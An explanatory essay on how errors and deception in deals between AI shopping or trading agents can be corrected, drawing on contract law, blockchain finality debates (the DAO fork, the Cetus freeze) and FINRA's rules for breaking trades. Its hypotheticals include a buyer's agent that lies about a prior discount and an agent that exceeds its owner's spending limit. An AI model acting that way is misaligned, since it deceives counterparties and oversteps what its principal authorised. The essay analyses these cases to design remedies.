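# Correcting and undoing mistaken or manipulated deals between AI agents

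## How two automated systems make a deal and how it goes wrong

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act for someone else, for example by negotiating, ordering or paying. When the buyer and the seller each use one, the two programs can agree to a sale without any person reading the terms. The result will often be roughly what both sides wanted, but sometimes it will not, because one program used an old price, misread its user's request, or relied on a false statement from the other side. Somebody then has to notice the error, decide whether the deal stands, and either undo it or leave the loss with whoever suffered it.

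An agent's deployer is the person or company it acts for, and the counterparty is the other side of the deal. The problem and most of the proposed answers predate AI. Stock exchanges, courts and card networks have long dealt with accidental orders, and each developed rules for its own kind of transaction. The same AI agent might buy both shares and furniture, so rules that were developed separately now apply to the same software.

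### From instruction to delivery

A sale between two agents has five steps. The deployer tells its agent what to buy or sell, at what price, and by when. One agent makes an offer definite enough that a yes from the other completes the contract. The other agent accepts or makes a counteroffer, which starts the exchange again. Payment and delivery follow acceptance.

In *Project Deal*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put this sequence into practice among its San Francisco staff for a week in December 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, Claude first briefly interviewed each participant about what they wanted to sell, the lowest price they would take, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings, exchanged counteroffers and closed 186 deals, all in ordinary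 language. The employees then brought in the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, and handed them over.

The agents had therefore agreed some time before settlement, when money or goods change hands. An employee who disliked the bargain could at least object before handing over the snowboard. Other systems leave almost no time between agreement and settlement. A smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out a deal automatically once its conditions are met, can settle within seconds of acceptance. Many blockchain payments also have finality, which means that nobody can reverse them once they settle, whether by rule or for technical reasons.

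*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, proposes dividing the payment step into three layers. In the top layer, an AI model turns a user's loose request into a specific order, and the same request may produce different orders on different occasions. In the middle layer, fixed rules test the order against spending limits, fraud checks and, in newer systems, a mandate, which is a signed digital record of what the user authorised the agent to buy or pay. In the bottom layer, the settlement system executes any order that passes, without reinterpreting it. The note offers this as a design principle, and not every existing system follows it. The division keeps guesswork out of settlement, but an order for the wrong thing will still go through if it passes the tests.

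### Why the result is a contract

In the United States, two electronic agents can form a contract under Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. The Act defines an electronic agent broadly, as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, one enacted version, allows such contracts "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". According to the official comment to the Act, the intention a contract needs comes from the programming and use of the machine. The law firm Proskauer objects that this assumes the programmer and user want the same thing, whereas the developer of an AI agent might steer purchases toward a favoured shop. Proskauer still reads the Act as placing responsibility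 on the user by default. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a post by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, likewise concludes that agents can probably bind the people they act for.

Section 14 establishes only that a contract can exist. How an error affects that contract depends mostly on ordinary contract law. A void contract never had legal effect, while a voidable one remains in force until the wronged party sets it aside. Setting it aside is called rescission, and it returns both parties to their positions before the contract. Courts grant relief for a unilateral mistake, which only one party made, under narrower conditions than for a mistake both parties shared. Section 10 of UETA adds a separate right to correct certain errors.

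### Agent commerce at the end of 2026

Purchases by agents were still rare in late 2026 but growing fast. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate from Ndidi Oteh, chief executive of the marketing and design firm Accenture Song, that agents made less than 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Oteh thought the share could reach 10% a year later. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agent orders over the holiday week were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season and averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Forter sells fraud prevention to online shops and counts only the merchants on its own network, so the 197-fold increase may not hold for the whole market.

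In the week of 23 November, four in five of the agent orders that Forter counted went through a shop's ordinary web pages, where the agent filled the cart and the forms as a person would. Most agent shopping was an AI agent buying at a posted price, while haggling between two AI agents remained closer to an experiment. The law may treat the two cases much the same, because UETA's definition of an electronic agent is broad enough to cover the shop's automatic ordering system too.

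OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, at first for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. The wallet lets OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, pay with a user's card, and OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user adds a card once and then approves each purchase. The dot helps to prepare the purchase, and the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with something like a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet then pays with a token that stands in for the card number.

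OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on amount, category or period, instead of approving each one. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, welcomes the change, arguing that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". Proskauer worries that even where approval is still required, users may grow used to their agents and approve without reading. Businesses may delegate sooner than households. Fortune (2026), for example, described a Mastercard plan under which a coffee shop could authorise an agent to buy web and advertising services for a campaign. Some large sellers are keeping agents out. Steele notes that Amazon moved to block Muse, Meta's agent, and that United Airlines announced limits on agent access to its digital platforms.

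### What goes wrong

In autumn 2026 the card network Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood the shopper's preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. Some of the other 43% of trips may have ended without a purchase, but Wahba reports many wrong purchases.

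Errors also occur when both sides use agents. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a range of models negotiate and transact for consumers and merchants. Some models got much better deals for their users than others, and some overspent or agreed to unreasonable terms, which could cause losses for either side. The experiment dates from mid-2025, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the Visa test suggests that misunderstandings, at least, still occur.

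Lawyers have collected hypothetical mishaps of their own, among them Proskauer and Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*. Sorted by cause, and with some additions, the failures look like this:

| Cause | What happens | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The deployer supplies a wrong figure and the agent carries it out correctly | A clerk enters 1,000 units instead of 100 |
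| Stale data | The agent relies on a figure that used to be right | Nobody has updated the price list since last season |
| Software fault | A program or a connection malfunctions | Duplicate orders for a games console use up the customer's credit (Stern and Greenwood) |
| Misread instruction | The model takes the user's words in the wrong sense | A request for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food becomes an order for 101 two-packs (Proskauer) |
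| Exceeded authority | The agent goes past a limit that the user set | The agent pays £250 for running shoes when the limit was $100 (Proskauer) |
| Deception by the other side | A false statement brings about the deal | A buyer's agent invents an earlier promise of a discount |

Misreading an instruction is harder for a payment system to catch than exceeding authority. The system can compare £250 with a limit of $100 and refuse, but it has no such simple test for whether the user would have liked the shoes. Wagman imagines a family that asks an agent to book a holiday within a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes checked bags. Every payment is authorised, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. A mandate that recorded only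 the budget would have allowed all of these purchases.

The missing bags also show that deception can be hard to tell apart from ordinary bargaining. If the airline's agent stated the change plainly, the family's agent made a poor bargain, but if the airline's agent hid the change, the family has a grievance against the airline as well as its own software.

How much the counterparty could see matters for the other causes too. Stern and Greenwood describe an agent that books a customer into a hotel in Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, but its ignorance becomes harder to defend when they add a reservation note that mentions the Texas conference. Most sales include no such clue, so the counterparty can't distinguish a misread instruction from a deliberate order. A dishonest deployer could take advantage of this. *AI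 Agents and the Law* (2025) warns of principals who send an agent into risky transactions and back out of the ones that turn out badly. Any rule that forgives honest errors therefore needs a way to distinguish them from deals the principal merely regrets.

### The tablet sale

Suppose a wholesaler sells tablet computers at $400 each through a selling agent. The agent reads an outdated price in the company's records and offers 1,000 tablets at $40 each. A buyer's agent accepts. The buyer pays $40,000, and a warehouse that both companies use transfers the tablets to the buyer's account. The wholesaler meant to receive $400,000, so the shortfall is $360,000. Within the hour, before anyone at either company has looked at the sale, the buyer's agent resells 600 of the tablets to other customers.

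In a second version, the wholesaler's records are correct, but the buyer's agent falsely states that the wholesaler has already agreed to $40 for this order, and the selling agent lowers its price in response. The sums are the same, but now the buyer's side caused the error. In the first version, the buyer's agent only accepted an offer, though perhaps the buyer should have been suspicious of a price at a tenth of the usual level.

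### Four chances to correct it

The wholesaler can generally withdraw the offer without loss until the buyer's agent accepts it. An automatic check against a reference price, the price used to measure a suspect trade, would catch a $40 offer when the usual price is $400. A kill switch, which stops an automated system from sending further orders or payments, would keep the selling agent from repeating the offer to the next customer.

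Acceptance creates a contract, but for a while the wholesaler may still have the tablets and the buyer may still have the money. The wholesaler can prevent the loss by holding the goods back, but the buyer may sue for breach if the contract turns out to be valid. In securities markets, an exchange or regulator can cancel an executed trade, and commonly does so before settlement. This cancellation is called a trade break, or a "bust" among traders.

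After settlement, rescission would return the tablets to the wholesaler and $40,000 to the buyer. A chargeback, which returns a card payment to the payer after a dispute under the card network's rules, would not help here because the seller is the one who lost money. If nobody can erase the original step, a compensating action may offset it. In many consumer cases this is a refund, and in the tablet sale it would be an additional payment from the buyer.

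The 600 resold tablets now belong to people who had no part in the error, paid for what they received, and may have known nothing about the first sale. If the wholesaler took back the 400 tablets the buyer still holds and refunded $40 for each, it would make up $144,000 of the shortfall. It could recover the other $216,000 only as money from the buyer, unless some rule allowed it to pursue the new owners. A manager who reviewed the agent's sales at the end of each day would learn of the mistake only several hours after the last of the 600 had been resold.

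## The case for letting every completed deal stand

Another option is a rule of finality, under which the tablet sale would stand and the wholesaler would bear the $360,000 loss.

Contract law already holds people to most of their bad bargains. One reason, according to *Making Mistakes with Machines* (Dhanoa, 2021), is that a party who regrets a deal may invent a mistake afterwards. Singapore's courts were similarly strict about software in *Quoine v B2C2*, where they refused to treat trades at about 250 times the going rate as void for mistake. *I, Contract* (Giancaspro, 2022) expects the law of mistake to be little help in most cases where an autonomous program makes a bad decision within its instructions. The most committed defenders of finality, most of whom work on blockchains, go further than any court.

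### What finality protects

Once a deal settles, other people start to rely on it. The customers who bought the 600 resold tablets had no practical way to check what the buyer had paid for them, or why. If the wholesaler could reopen the first sale and reclaim the goods, every later customer would have to investigate a tablet's history or demand a discount for the risk.

The same worry applies to money. Ethereum Classic is a blockchain community that broke away from the larger Ethereum network in 2016 over the reversal of a theft. In its Declaration of Independence, the community argued that reversal destroys fungibility, the property that any unit of a currency is as good as any other, because a coin with a suspect past becomes worth less than a clean one.

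Finality also puts the cost of an error on the party best able to prevent it. The wholesaler could have updated its price list or set a minimum price, whereas the buyer's agent saw only a cheap offer. A wholesaler that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a strong reason to build a better agent.

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compares the terms of five companies that offer AI trading agents to retail customers, including Robinhood and Coinbase. All five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Coinbase also lets the customer keep the agent's money in a separate sub-account and cap the size of its trades. These terms fit the argument about care, although platforms also have an obvious interest in not paying for their customers' losses.

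The last argument is that making some deals reversible gives somebody the power to choose which ones. Arvicco (2016), in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, asks who would decide that a transaction was theft, under what body of law, and with what right of appeal. Arvicco, a supporter of Ethereum Classic, considers a one-off exception even worse than a standing tribunal, because only victims with the right friends would get their money back and litigants could cite the exception as a precedent for reversals of their own.

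### How a blockchain makes a transfer final

A bank can correct entries in its own ledger. On a blockchain, as Giancaspro explains, every participating computer holds a complete copy of the ledger, and changing the record requires the network's agreement. An account owner moves money by signing a transaction with a secret key. The network checks the signature, adds the transaction to the ledger, and builds later entries on top of it. Sending the money back requires the recipient's key, and no bank or administrator has a copy. A sender who makes a mistake can therefore ask the recipient for a refund but has no technical way to force one.

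The operators who run a blockchain network can still intervene if enough of them agree. They can freeze the money in an account by refusing to process further transactions from it. They can also install new software that moves the money without the owner's signature. A software change that the old version would reject is called a hard fork, because operators who decline the new version continue with a separate ledger. So a single user can't undo a completed transaction, but it stays final only as long as the operators as a group leave the ledger alone.

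### What "code is law" claims

According to Myers, in *“Code Is Law” Shall Be The Whole Of The Law*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig used the phrase "code is law" to point out that software constrains what people do online much as law does. Early Ethereum users turned this description into a rule that a program's result should stand.

Defenders of the rule disagree about how much it covers. Arvicco compares it to gravity. A piano pushed out of a window will fall, but killing a passer-by with it is still illegal, even though it breaks no law of physics. On this view, a transaction is final on the blockchain, but any dispute about who owes what to whom goes to the ordinary courts. *People Are Bound by Law, Ethereum Classic Is Not* (McIntyre, 2023) makes the same distinction.

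Ethereum Classic's *Code is Law* goes further, describing future "virtual jurisdictions" that would operate above national legal systems and sometimes in place of them. People who use a smart contract accept whatever its code does, even if it contains a mistake, and get no refund unless the code provides one. Yet according to the same text, a believer in the slogan can support returning stolen funds through local law while opposing any change to the ledger.

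Arvicco's version is much easier to defend because it leaves the victim with a legal claim. But the claim is only useful against an identifiable person with assets a court can reach. A victim who knows only the address of an anonymous wallet, perhaps one an AI agent controls, may have nobody to sue.

### The DAO theft and the Ethereum fork

Ethereum's founders advertised applications that would run "exactly as programmed" without third-party interference. A theft tested that promise when the network was about a year old.

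The DAO was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum smart contracts. It had raised more than $160 million from over 10,000 people and held roughly 15% of all ether, Ethereum's currency, by Dhanoa's account. On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and began moving ether into an offshoot of the fund, taking about $60 million, according to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026). Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, announced the attack the same day. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), he pointed out that the fund's own rules would stop the attacker from withdrawing anything for at least another 27 days or so. Without that delay, the ether could have spread across the network before anyone had agreed on what to do.

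Someone writing in the attacker's name soon defended the withdrawal in an open letter. Dhanoa quotes the writer's claim to 3,641,694 ether, taken "legally through the terms of a smart contract". The writer thanked The DAO for the reward and threatened to sue anyone who froze or seized it, though no lawsuit followed. If users really accept whatever the code does, this argument is hard to fault. The trader who drained the Mango Markets exchange in 2022 offered a similar defence.

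Ethereum's developers first proposed a freeze. In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) announced software that let miners, who at the time added transactions to the ledger, vote on whether to block withdrawals from the fund and all its offshoots. Szilágyi stressed that this would not reverse any completed transaction. But it would have trapped the money of investors who had left the fund legitimately, at least until a later update exempted them. The freeze never took effect. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers known as Robin Hood tried, as Fortune (2016) put it, to steal the money back, and partly succeeded.

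The developers then turned to a hard fork. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, set out how it would work:

- The developers would list the accounts of The DAO and its offshoots.
- At block 1,920,000 of the ledger, every computer running the new software would move all the ether in those accounts to a recovery contract.
- Investors could then hand in their DAO tokens and withdraw one ether for every 100.

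The fork went through on 20 July 2016. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that it had moved about 12 million ether, of which about 4.5 million had already reached investors. The total was more than three times what the attacker claimed because it included ether that the friendly hackers had taken into safekeeping.

*EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the formal record of the fork, describes it as an "irregular state change" that transferred balances without changing Ethereum's ordinary rules. The attacker's transactions stayed in the history, so Fortune's 2016 description of the fork as a full rollback is slightly misleading. The fork was closer to a compensating action, except that the network imposed it without the attacker's consent.

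Before the fork, any holder of ether could vote on it through a website called Carbonvote. The result would determine whether Geth, the Ethereum Foundation's software for running the network, adopted the fork by default. Wilcke introduced the vote by saying that "no decision is the right one". More than 85% of the votes favoured the fork, and after it took effect Buterin reported that roughly 85% of miners were working on the new ledger. The figure for miners probably overstates their enthusiasm. One mining pool voted 65% against supporting the fork but joined anyway, because the other large pools had and it did not want to risk its members' income on a ledger that might be abandoned.

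The people who refused the new software kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the ether. Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on both ledgers. The Foundation put its resources behind the forked version. Because a payment signed for one ledger could now be copied and repeated on the other, Buterin advised users to separate their holdings before using their Classic coins. According to Ethereum Classic's Declaration of Independence, the failure to prevent these repeats cost exchanges and thousands of users their ether. If so, the rescue of The DAO caused losses for people who had never invested in it.

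Supporters of the fork thought the alternative was worse. All ether was worth only about $1.5 billion at the time, and Fortune's 2026 article, written by a participant in the fork, argues that the attacker's share was large enough to destabilise the system. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* credits the episode with establishing Ethereum's "social layer", the people who uphold the network and set its priorities. On this reading, the ledger was always a tool of its community, which was entitled to correct it.

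Opponents replied that the network had worked correctly. Ethereum Classic (2025) still describes the fork as reversing the outcome of a single smart contract, when Ethereum itself had no fault to repair. The Declaration called the Carbonvote unrepresentative and said its organisers had labelled it unofficial until the day before they relied on it. In 2016, Fortune also reported a complaint that some prominent people with money in The DAO had lobbied for the rescue.

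Routine reversals did not follow, which partly answers Arvicco's fear of precedent. Phifer, Levy and Youngblom (2018) wrote in *EIP-867* that requests to recover frozen funds on Ethereum were "almost never successful". They proposed a standard procedure for cases where nobody directly affected disagreed about the right outcome. Their model case was a fundraiser that published the wrong address, leading 328 users to send 501 ether to an account nobody could open. A customer who merely thought a supplier had done a bad job would not qualify. The proposal has stalled, so even an undisputed mistake has no regular remedy. This supports the other half of Arvicco's complaint, since a fund with 15% of the currency got an exception that those 328 users probably would not get.

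### The Cetus freeze and vote

Nine years later, the Sui network reversed a theft with a much faster and narrower procedure. On 22 May 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui's smart contracts. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* recounts that the attacker moved roughly $61 million of it to Ethereum before Sui's validators, the operators who confirm transactions on the network, stopped processing transactions from the attacker's accounts. Their quick action trapped the other $162 million.

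Sui's validators froze the stolen money before anyone voted. Cetus then asked for a vote on returning it to users, and Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) sets out the rules. Each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, the coins that it and its backers had committed to the network. Validators holding more than half of the stake had to vote yes or no, and the yes votes had to outweigh the no votes. The Foundation left out its own stake to stay neutral. Voting opened on 27 May and could have lasted a week, but it closed after two days with 90.9% of the stake in favour. Less than 1% voted against, according to The Defiant's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*.

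The software update that followed let a designated address act as the attacker's two accounts, but only for one transaction each, both specified in advance. The money went to a wallet that needed four of six keys to open. Cetus, the Foundation and the security auditor OtterSec held two keys each, and they were to keep the money in trust until Cetus repaid its users.

The vote could not recover the $61 million on Ethereum, where Sui's validators have no power. Cetus had to promise to cover that part from its own reserves and a loan from the Foundation, as CryptoSlate's *Cetus seeks Sui community nod to unlock $162M to make users whole* reports. The Foundation was therefore the lender, a keyholder and the organiser of the vote. Excluding its stake dealt with one conflict of interest, but the Foundation still had an interest in the outcome.

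Some networks give emergency powers to a small committee. In April 2026, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, froze more than 30,000 ether linked to the theft from the KelpDAO project (Miller, 2026, *Implications of Arbitrum's ETH Freeze Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*).

The DAO and Cetus votes are good evidence that communities built on finality will give it up when the theft is obvious and large and the money can still be recovered. They are much weaker evidence about honest mistakes and disputed bargains. Both votes involved a large group of victims and a single anonymous thief, so it was fairly easy to agree on who should have the money.

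### An AI agent's mistaken tip

On 22 February 2026 an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde accidentally gave away a fortune in cryptocurrency. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built it a few days earlier, given it a wallet with $50,000 and, as Finder notes, told it to "make no mistakes". Strangers created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. It began regularly sending small gifts of these tokens to people who begged from it on X. When one user asked for four units of the currency solana, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent sent all 52 million tokens it had.

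In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published as pashpashpash, Pash traces the error to a crash. Earlier that day, an overlong name in a software request had made the agent's conversation history unusable, and Pash had to start a new session. The agent reread old transcripts and relearned its habit of giving to beggars, but it had no record of the tokens that strangers had given it. It bought about $300 worth for the new gift, checked its balance only afterward, and assumed it had just bought all 52 million tokens it held. Pash at first suspected an attack but found none.

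The reports disagree about how much the agent lost and how much it meant to send. Pash put the loss at roughly $450,000, and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) put it at $441,000. The widely repeated figure of $250,000 comes from the agent's own posts. In those posts, which ForkLog quotes, the agent also said it had meant to send $4, whereas Pash says it meant to send about $300. Anyone asked to undo the transfer would have had to work out what the agent intended, and a finality rule makes that inquiry unnecessary.

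Pash does not report getting any of the tokens back, and the OECD record lists irreversible transactions among the risks that the incident exposed. The wallet recovered because the mistake attracted so much attention that trading in the token surged, and the agent received a fee on every trade. By the end of the day, its wallet held more than $300,000. That money came from other traders, and few deployers could count on their mistakes attracting so much attention.

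The agent in this incident received nothing in exchange for the transfer, and no second agent negotiated or accepted a price, so there was no sale to undo. The argument from reliance is also weaker than it would be for a sale, because the recipient had paid nothing and had asked for only about $320.

Pash's experience gives the argument about care mixed support. Pash learned to check a balance before and after each transaction, and admitted to having run an older version of the agent software that may have lacked a fix for the fault. But the error happened even though Pash was an expert who already knew how such agents lose their memory. An ordinary customer who carries the same risk is far less able to reduce it.

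### Finality and the tablet sale

In the version where the selling agent reads an outdated price, finality leaves the buyer with a $360,000 windfall and protects the customers who bought the 600 resold tablets. It also avoids an argument over whether the price was a mistake or a clearance sale. The case is weaker for the 400 tablets still in the warehouse, which the buyer has not yet resold. A defender of finality would answer that someone would have to administer an exception for unsold goods, and that sellers would again claim mistakes whenever they regretted a price.

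A blockchain would not make this sale final by itself. If the buyer had paid in cryptocurrency, only the $40,000 payment to the wholesaler would be irreversible. The wholesaler's loss is in the tablets, and the warehouse is an ordinary company that can correct its own records. To prevent that, the parties would need a legal rule, a contract term, or a blockchain record of who owns the tablets.

In that last case, the wholesaler would be unlikely to get a rescue like The DAO's. The wholesaler's loss is less than 1% of the $60 million taken from The DAO in 2016, and the remedy would come too late. The buyer's agent resold the 600 tablets within an hour, whereas Ethereum took 33 days to move The DAO's ether and Sui took a week to reach a decision.

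In the other version, the buyer's agent lies about an earlier promise of a $40 price. Under the strict reading of "code is law", the sale still stands because the selling agent accepted the statement and could have checked it. The wholesaler would learn to verify everything a counterparty says, which is expensive, and the buyer would learn that a lying agent can earn $360,000 on one order. Only the seller would have an incentive to build a better agent.

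Arvicco's reading avoids this result. The transfers stand and the customers keep their tablets, but the wholesaler can sue the buyer for the money. To win, the wholesaler would have to identify the company behind the buyer's agent and prove what that agent said, so it would need a reliable record of the negotiation.

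## The case for breaking trades by a published price rule

On American stock markets, an official can break a completed trade if its price differs from a recent one by at least a percentage that the market published in advance. If a share that has been selling for $40 suddenly changes hands at $4, the official can cancel the trade the same day without finding out why either side agreed to it.

Supporters of a price rule share the worries about uncertainty and invented mistakes that lead others to defend finality. The rule addresses both worries because it doesn't depend on what the traders intended. It also partly answers Arvicco's complaint about favouritism, because officials set the percentage before anyone knows who will benefit.

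The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of these markets, says in its *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) that exchanges traditionally break a trade only when its price is so far from the market that the parties "should have been on notice" of a possible error. This limit addresses the concern that breaking a trade may be unfair to a buyer who merely accepted an offer. The price gap takes the place of evidence about what anyone knew. This reasoning suits software at least as well as people, since an agent with access to recent prices can check them before every purchase.

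### FINRA Rule 11892, step by step

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, supervised by the SEC. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* covers brokers' off-exchange trades in exchange-listed shares. The exchanges have largely identical rules for trades made on them.

A senior FINRA officer starts a review on their own initiative. Brokerage firms generally cannot start one, as FINRA (2010) explained when it introduced the rule. Today a firm can ask for a review if its own technical fault caused the trade, but it must certify that the fault was genuine. Exchanges have been more open to requests. Member firms had 30 minutes from the trade to apply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011).

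The FINRA officer generally has 30 minutes too, but starting from when the officer learns of the trade. In extraordinary circumstances, the deadline moves to the start of trading the next day.

The officer next checks whether the trade is open to review. Since October 2022, most trades between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. Eastern Time have not been reviewable, because a newer safeguard called price bands covers them. Trades outside those hours can still be reviewed, as can trades in the few securities the bands don't cover, such as warrants.

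For a reviewable trade, the officer needs a reference price. This is normally the last sale anywhere in the market immediately before the trade in question. The officer can choose another price if, for example, important news or a widespread system fault has made the last sale a poor guide. The trade is clearly erroneous if the gap between the two prices equals or exceeds these percentages:

| Situation | Normal hours, securities without price bands | Outside normal hours |
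|---|---|---|
| Reference price up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities affected within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities affected within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

When a disruption affects 20 or more securities, FINRA and the exchanges agree on a period to review and a reference price from before the disruption began. They then cancel every trade in that period that is at least 30% away from the reference price. FINRA treats these events separately because the number of trades may make immediate finality necessary. The wide margin can leave traders with losses that FINRA could otherwise reverse. If someone sells a single share 25% too cheaply in the evening, FINRA can cancel the sale, but the same sale would stand during a crash in 20 stocks.

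If an event involves fewer than five securities, the officer may also consider other circumstances, such as a system malfunction, recent news or a stock split. If the trade fails the test, the officer declares it void and notifies both parties. Officers could once change the terms of a trade instead, but FINRA gave up that power in 2010.

Suppose a share last sold for $40, and at 6 p.m. a broker's program mistakenly sells 500 of them for $30 each. The evening threshold for a $40 share is 10%, so any sale at $36 or below can be cancelled. This sale is 25% below the $40 reference price, so it qualifies. An officer who hears of it at 6:10 would normally have until 6:40 to cancel it. If the officer does, the seller keeps the shares and the buyer keeps the $15,000.

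If the program had instead sold at $36.01, the gap would have been just under 10% and the seller would have taken a $1,995 loss. At $36.00, the seller would have avoided a $2,000 loss. Any fixed threshold produces odd results for prices close to it, and traders put up with them because they can work out in advance where the threshold is.

A party can appeal a cancellation under FINRA's *11894. Review by the Uniform Practice Code (“UPC”) Committee*. The appeal must arrive in writing within 30 minutes of the notice, and the cancellation stays in force during the appeal. Both sides can submit written information to a panel of at least three people. At most half of them may have close ties to market making, the business of continuously offering to buy and sell. The panel generally decides the same day, or by the next trading day if the appeal arrives after 3 p.m.

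Nobody can appeal FINRA's refusal to break a trade or a ruling it makes jointly with an exchange. The rule therefore settles quickly who owns the shares, and the parties can still use the slower process of arbitration to resolve what they owe each other.

Under FINRA's *11891. General*, a firm that simply asserts that it entered an order wrongly, or forgot to update a quote, may not have shown that the trade was clearly erroneous. The tablet sale was similar, because nobody had corrected an old price. Under this rule, the wholesaler's explanation would do little to show that the sale was clearly erroneous, but the size of the price gap would help a great deal.

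The same general rule defines a clearly erroneous trade as one with an obvious error in any term, including the number of shares. But the percentages measure only price, so a program that bought ten times too many shares at the market price would probably have to keep them.

### The Flash Crash and the move to fixed criteria

Ten exchanges adopted new standards for breaking trades in October 2009, and FINRA's version took effect in February 2010. The 10%, 5% and 3% thresholds were already in place, but they were minimums, and officials could set a higher one in a particular case.

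In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 9% below the previous day's close and then rebounded. Some individual shares fell much further. According to Bloomberg Law, the exchanges voided 20,761 trades in 326 securities, but only where the price was at least 60% away from the reference price. Under that rule, someone who sold a share with a $40 reference price for $16 got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 did not and lost $23.

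Traders had no way to predict the 60% figure. BATS, an exchange operator, later told the SEC that choosing the percentage had delayed the announcement of which trades would be broken. The SEC concluded that the process had not been clear or transparent enough and cited reports that this had added to investors' confusion. In September 2010 it approved amendments that fixed the 10% and 30% thresholds for events in many stocks and removed most of the officials' freedom to depart from the published numbers.

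Several firms doubted that the changes would work. BlackRock, an asset manager, pointed out that officials could still choose the reference price in some cases, which mattered as much as choosing the percentage. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, worried that a trader could push an event into the 30% category by deliberately causing an erroneous trade in one more security. The SEC replied that it would pursue illegal manipulation. Knight Capital, a trading firm, preferred general principles to numerical rules.

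A case from June 2010 shows why officials wanted to keep some discretion over the reference price. An error of uncertain origin credited several brokerage firms' accounts with ten times the correct number of shares of a US Bancorp preferred stock. For three days people traded the shares at around $80, when the right price was around $800. Each sale was close in price to the one before it, so comparing it with the last sale would not have revealed the error.

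The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) halted trading in the shares and announced on 23 July that the trades would stand, since its deadline for cancelling them had long passed. Four days later, it filed a new interpretation of its rule, under which the three days counted as a single event, and said it would cancel all the trades. The outcome was probably fairer, but a published rule gives much less certainty if the exchange can reinterpret it afterward.

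FINRA's current rule provides for such cases. If a series of trades all rested on the same badly wrong information about an issue of shares, an officer must cancel them whatever the percentages, except any that have reached their settlement date.

Defenders of finality would expect a rule for breaking trades to make traders careless, since somebody else will cancel their worst errors. Regulators have tried to deal with carelessness separately. In June 2010 the Nasdaq exchange disclosed settlements with 20 firms, at $10,000 each, over weak safeguards against erroneous orders and frivolous requests to break trades. That November the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls designed to stop orders that appear erroneous. These duties apply even when the trade is cancelled.

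### Price bands

Some firms that wrote to the SEC in 2010 thought it would be better to prevent bad trades. The trading firm GETCO argued that price limits of the kind used in futures markets "would virtually eliminate clearly erroneous trades". The markets introduced such a system, called Limit Up-Limit Down, in 2013.

The system calculates a band around each share's average price over the preceding five minutes, and trades can execute only within the band. For a $20 share, the band might run from $18 to $22. A program's order to sell the share at $15 would not execute at that price. If the best quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses, which gives people time to find out whether the price has really changed.

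For nine years the bands and the older rule operated side by side with different reference prices and percentages, so officials could cancel a trade that the bands had allowed. FINRA (2022) proposed to end most of this overlap, following a similar change that the SEC had approved for one of the Cboe exchanges. It said that the bands arguably gave better protection because they prevented erroneous trades in the first place, and that traders wanted to know that a trade inside the band would stand. An earlier amendment had also narrowed the bands around the open and close of trading, when they had been widest. From 1 October 2022, officials could review a trade during normal hours only in a short list of exceptional cases.

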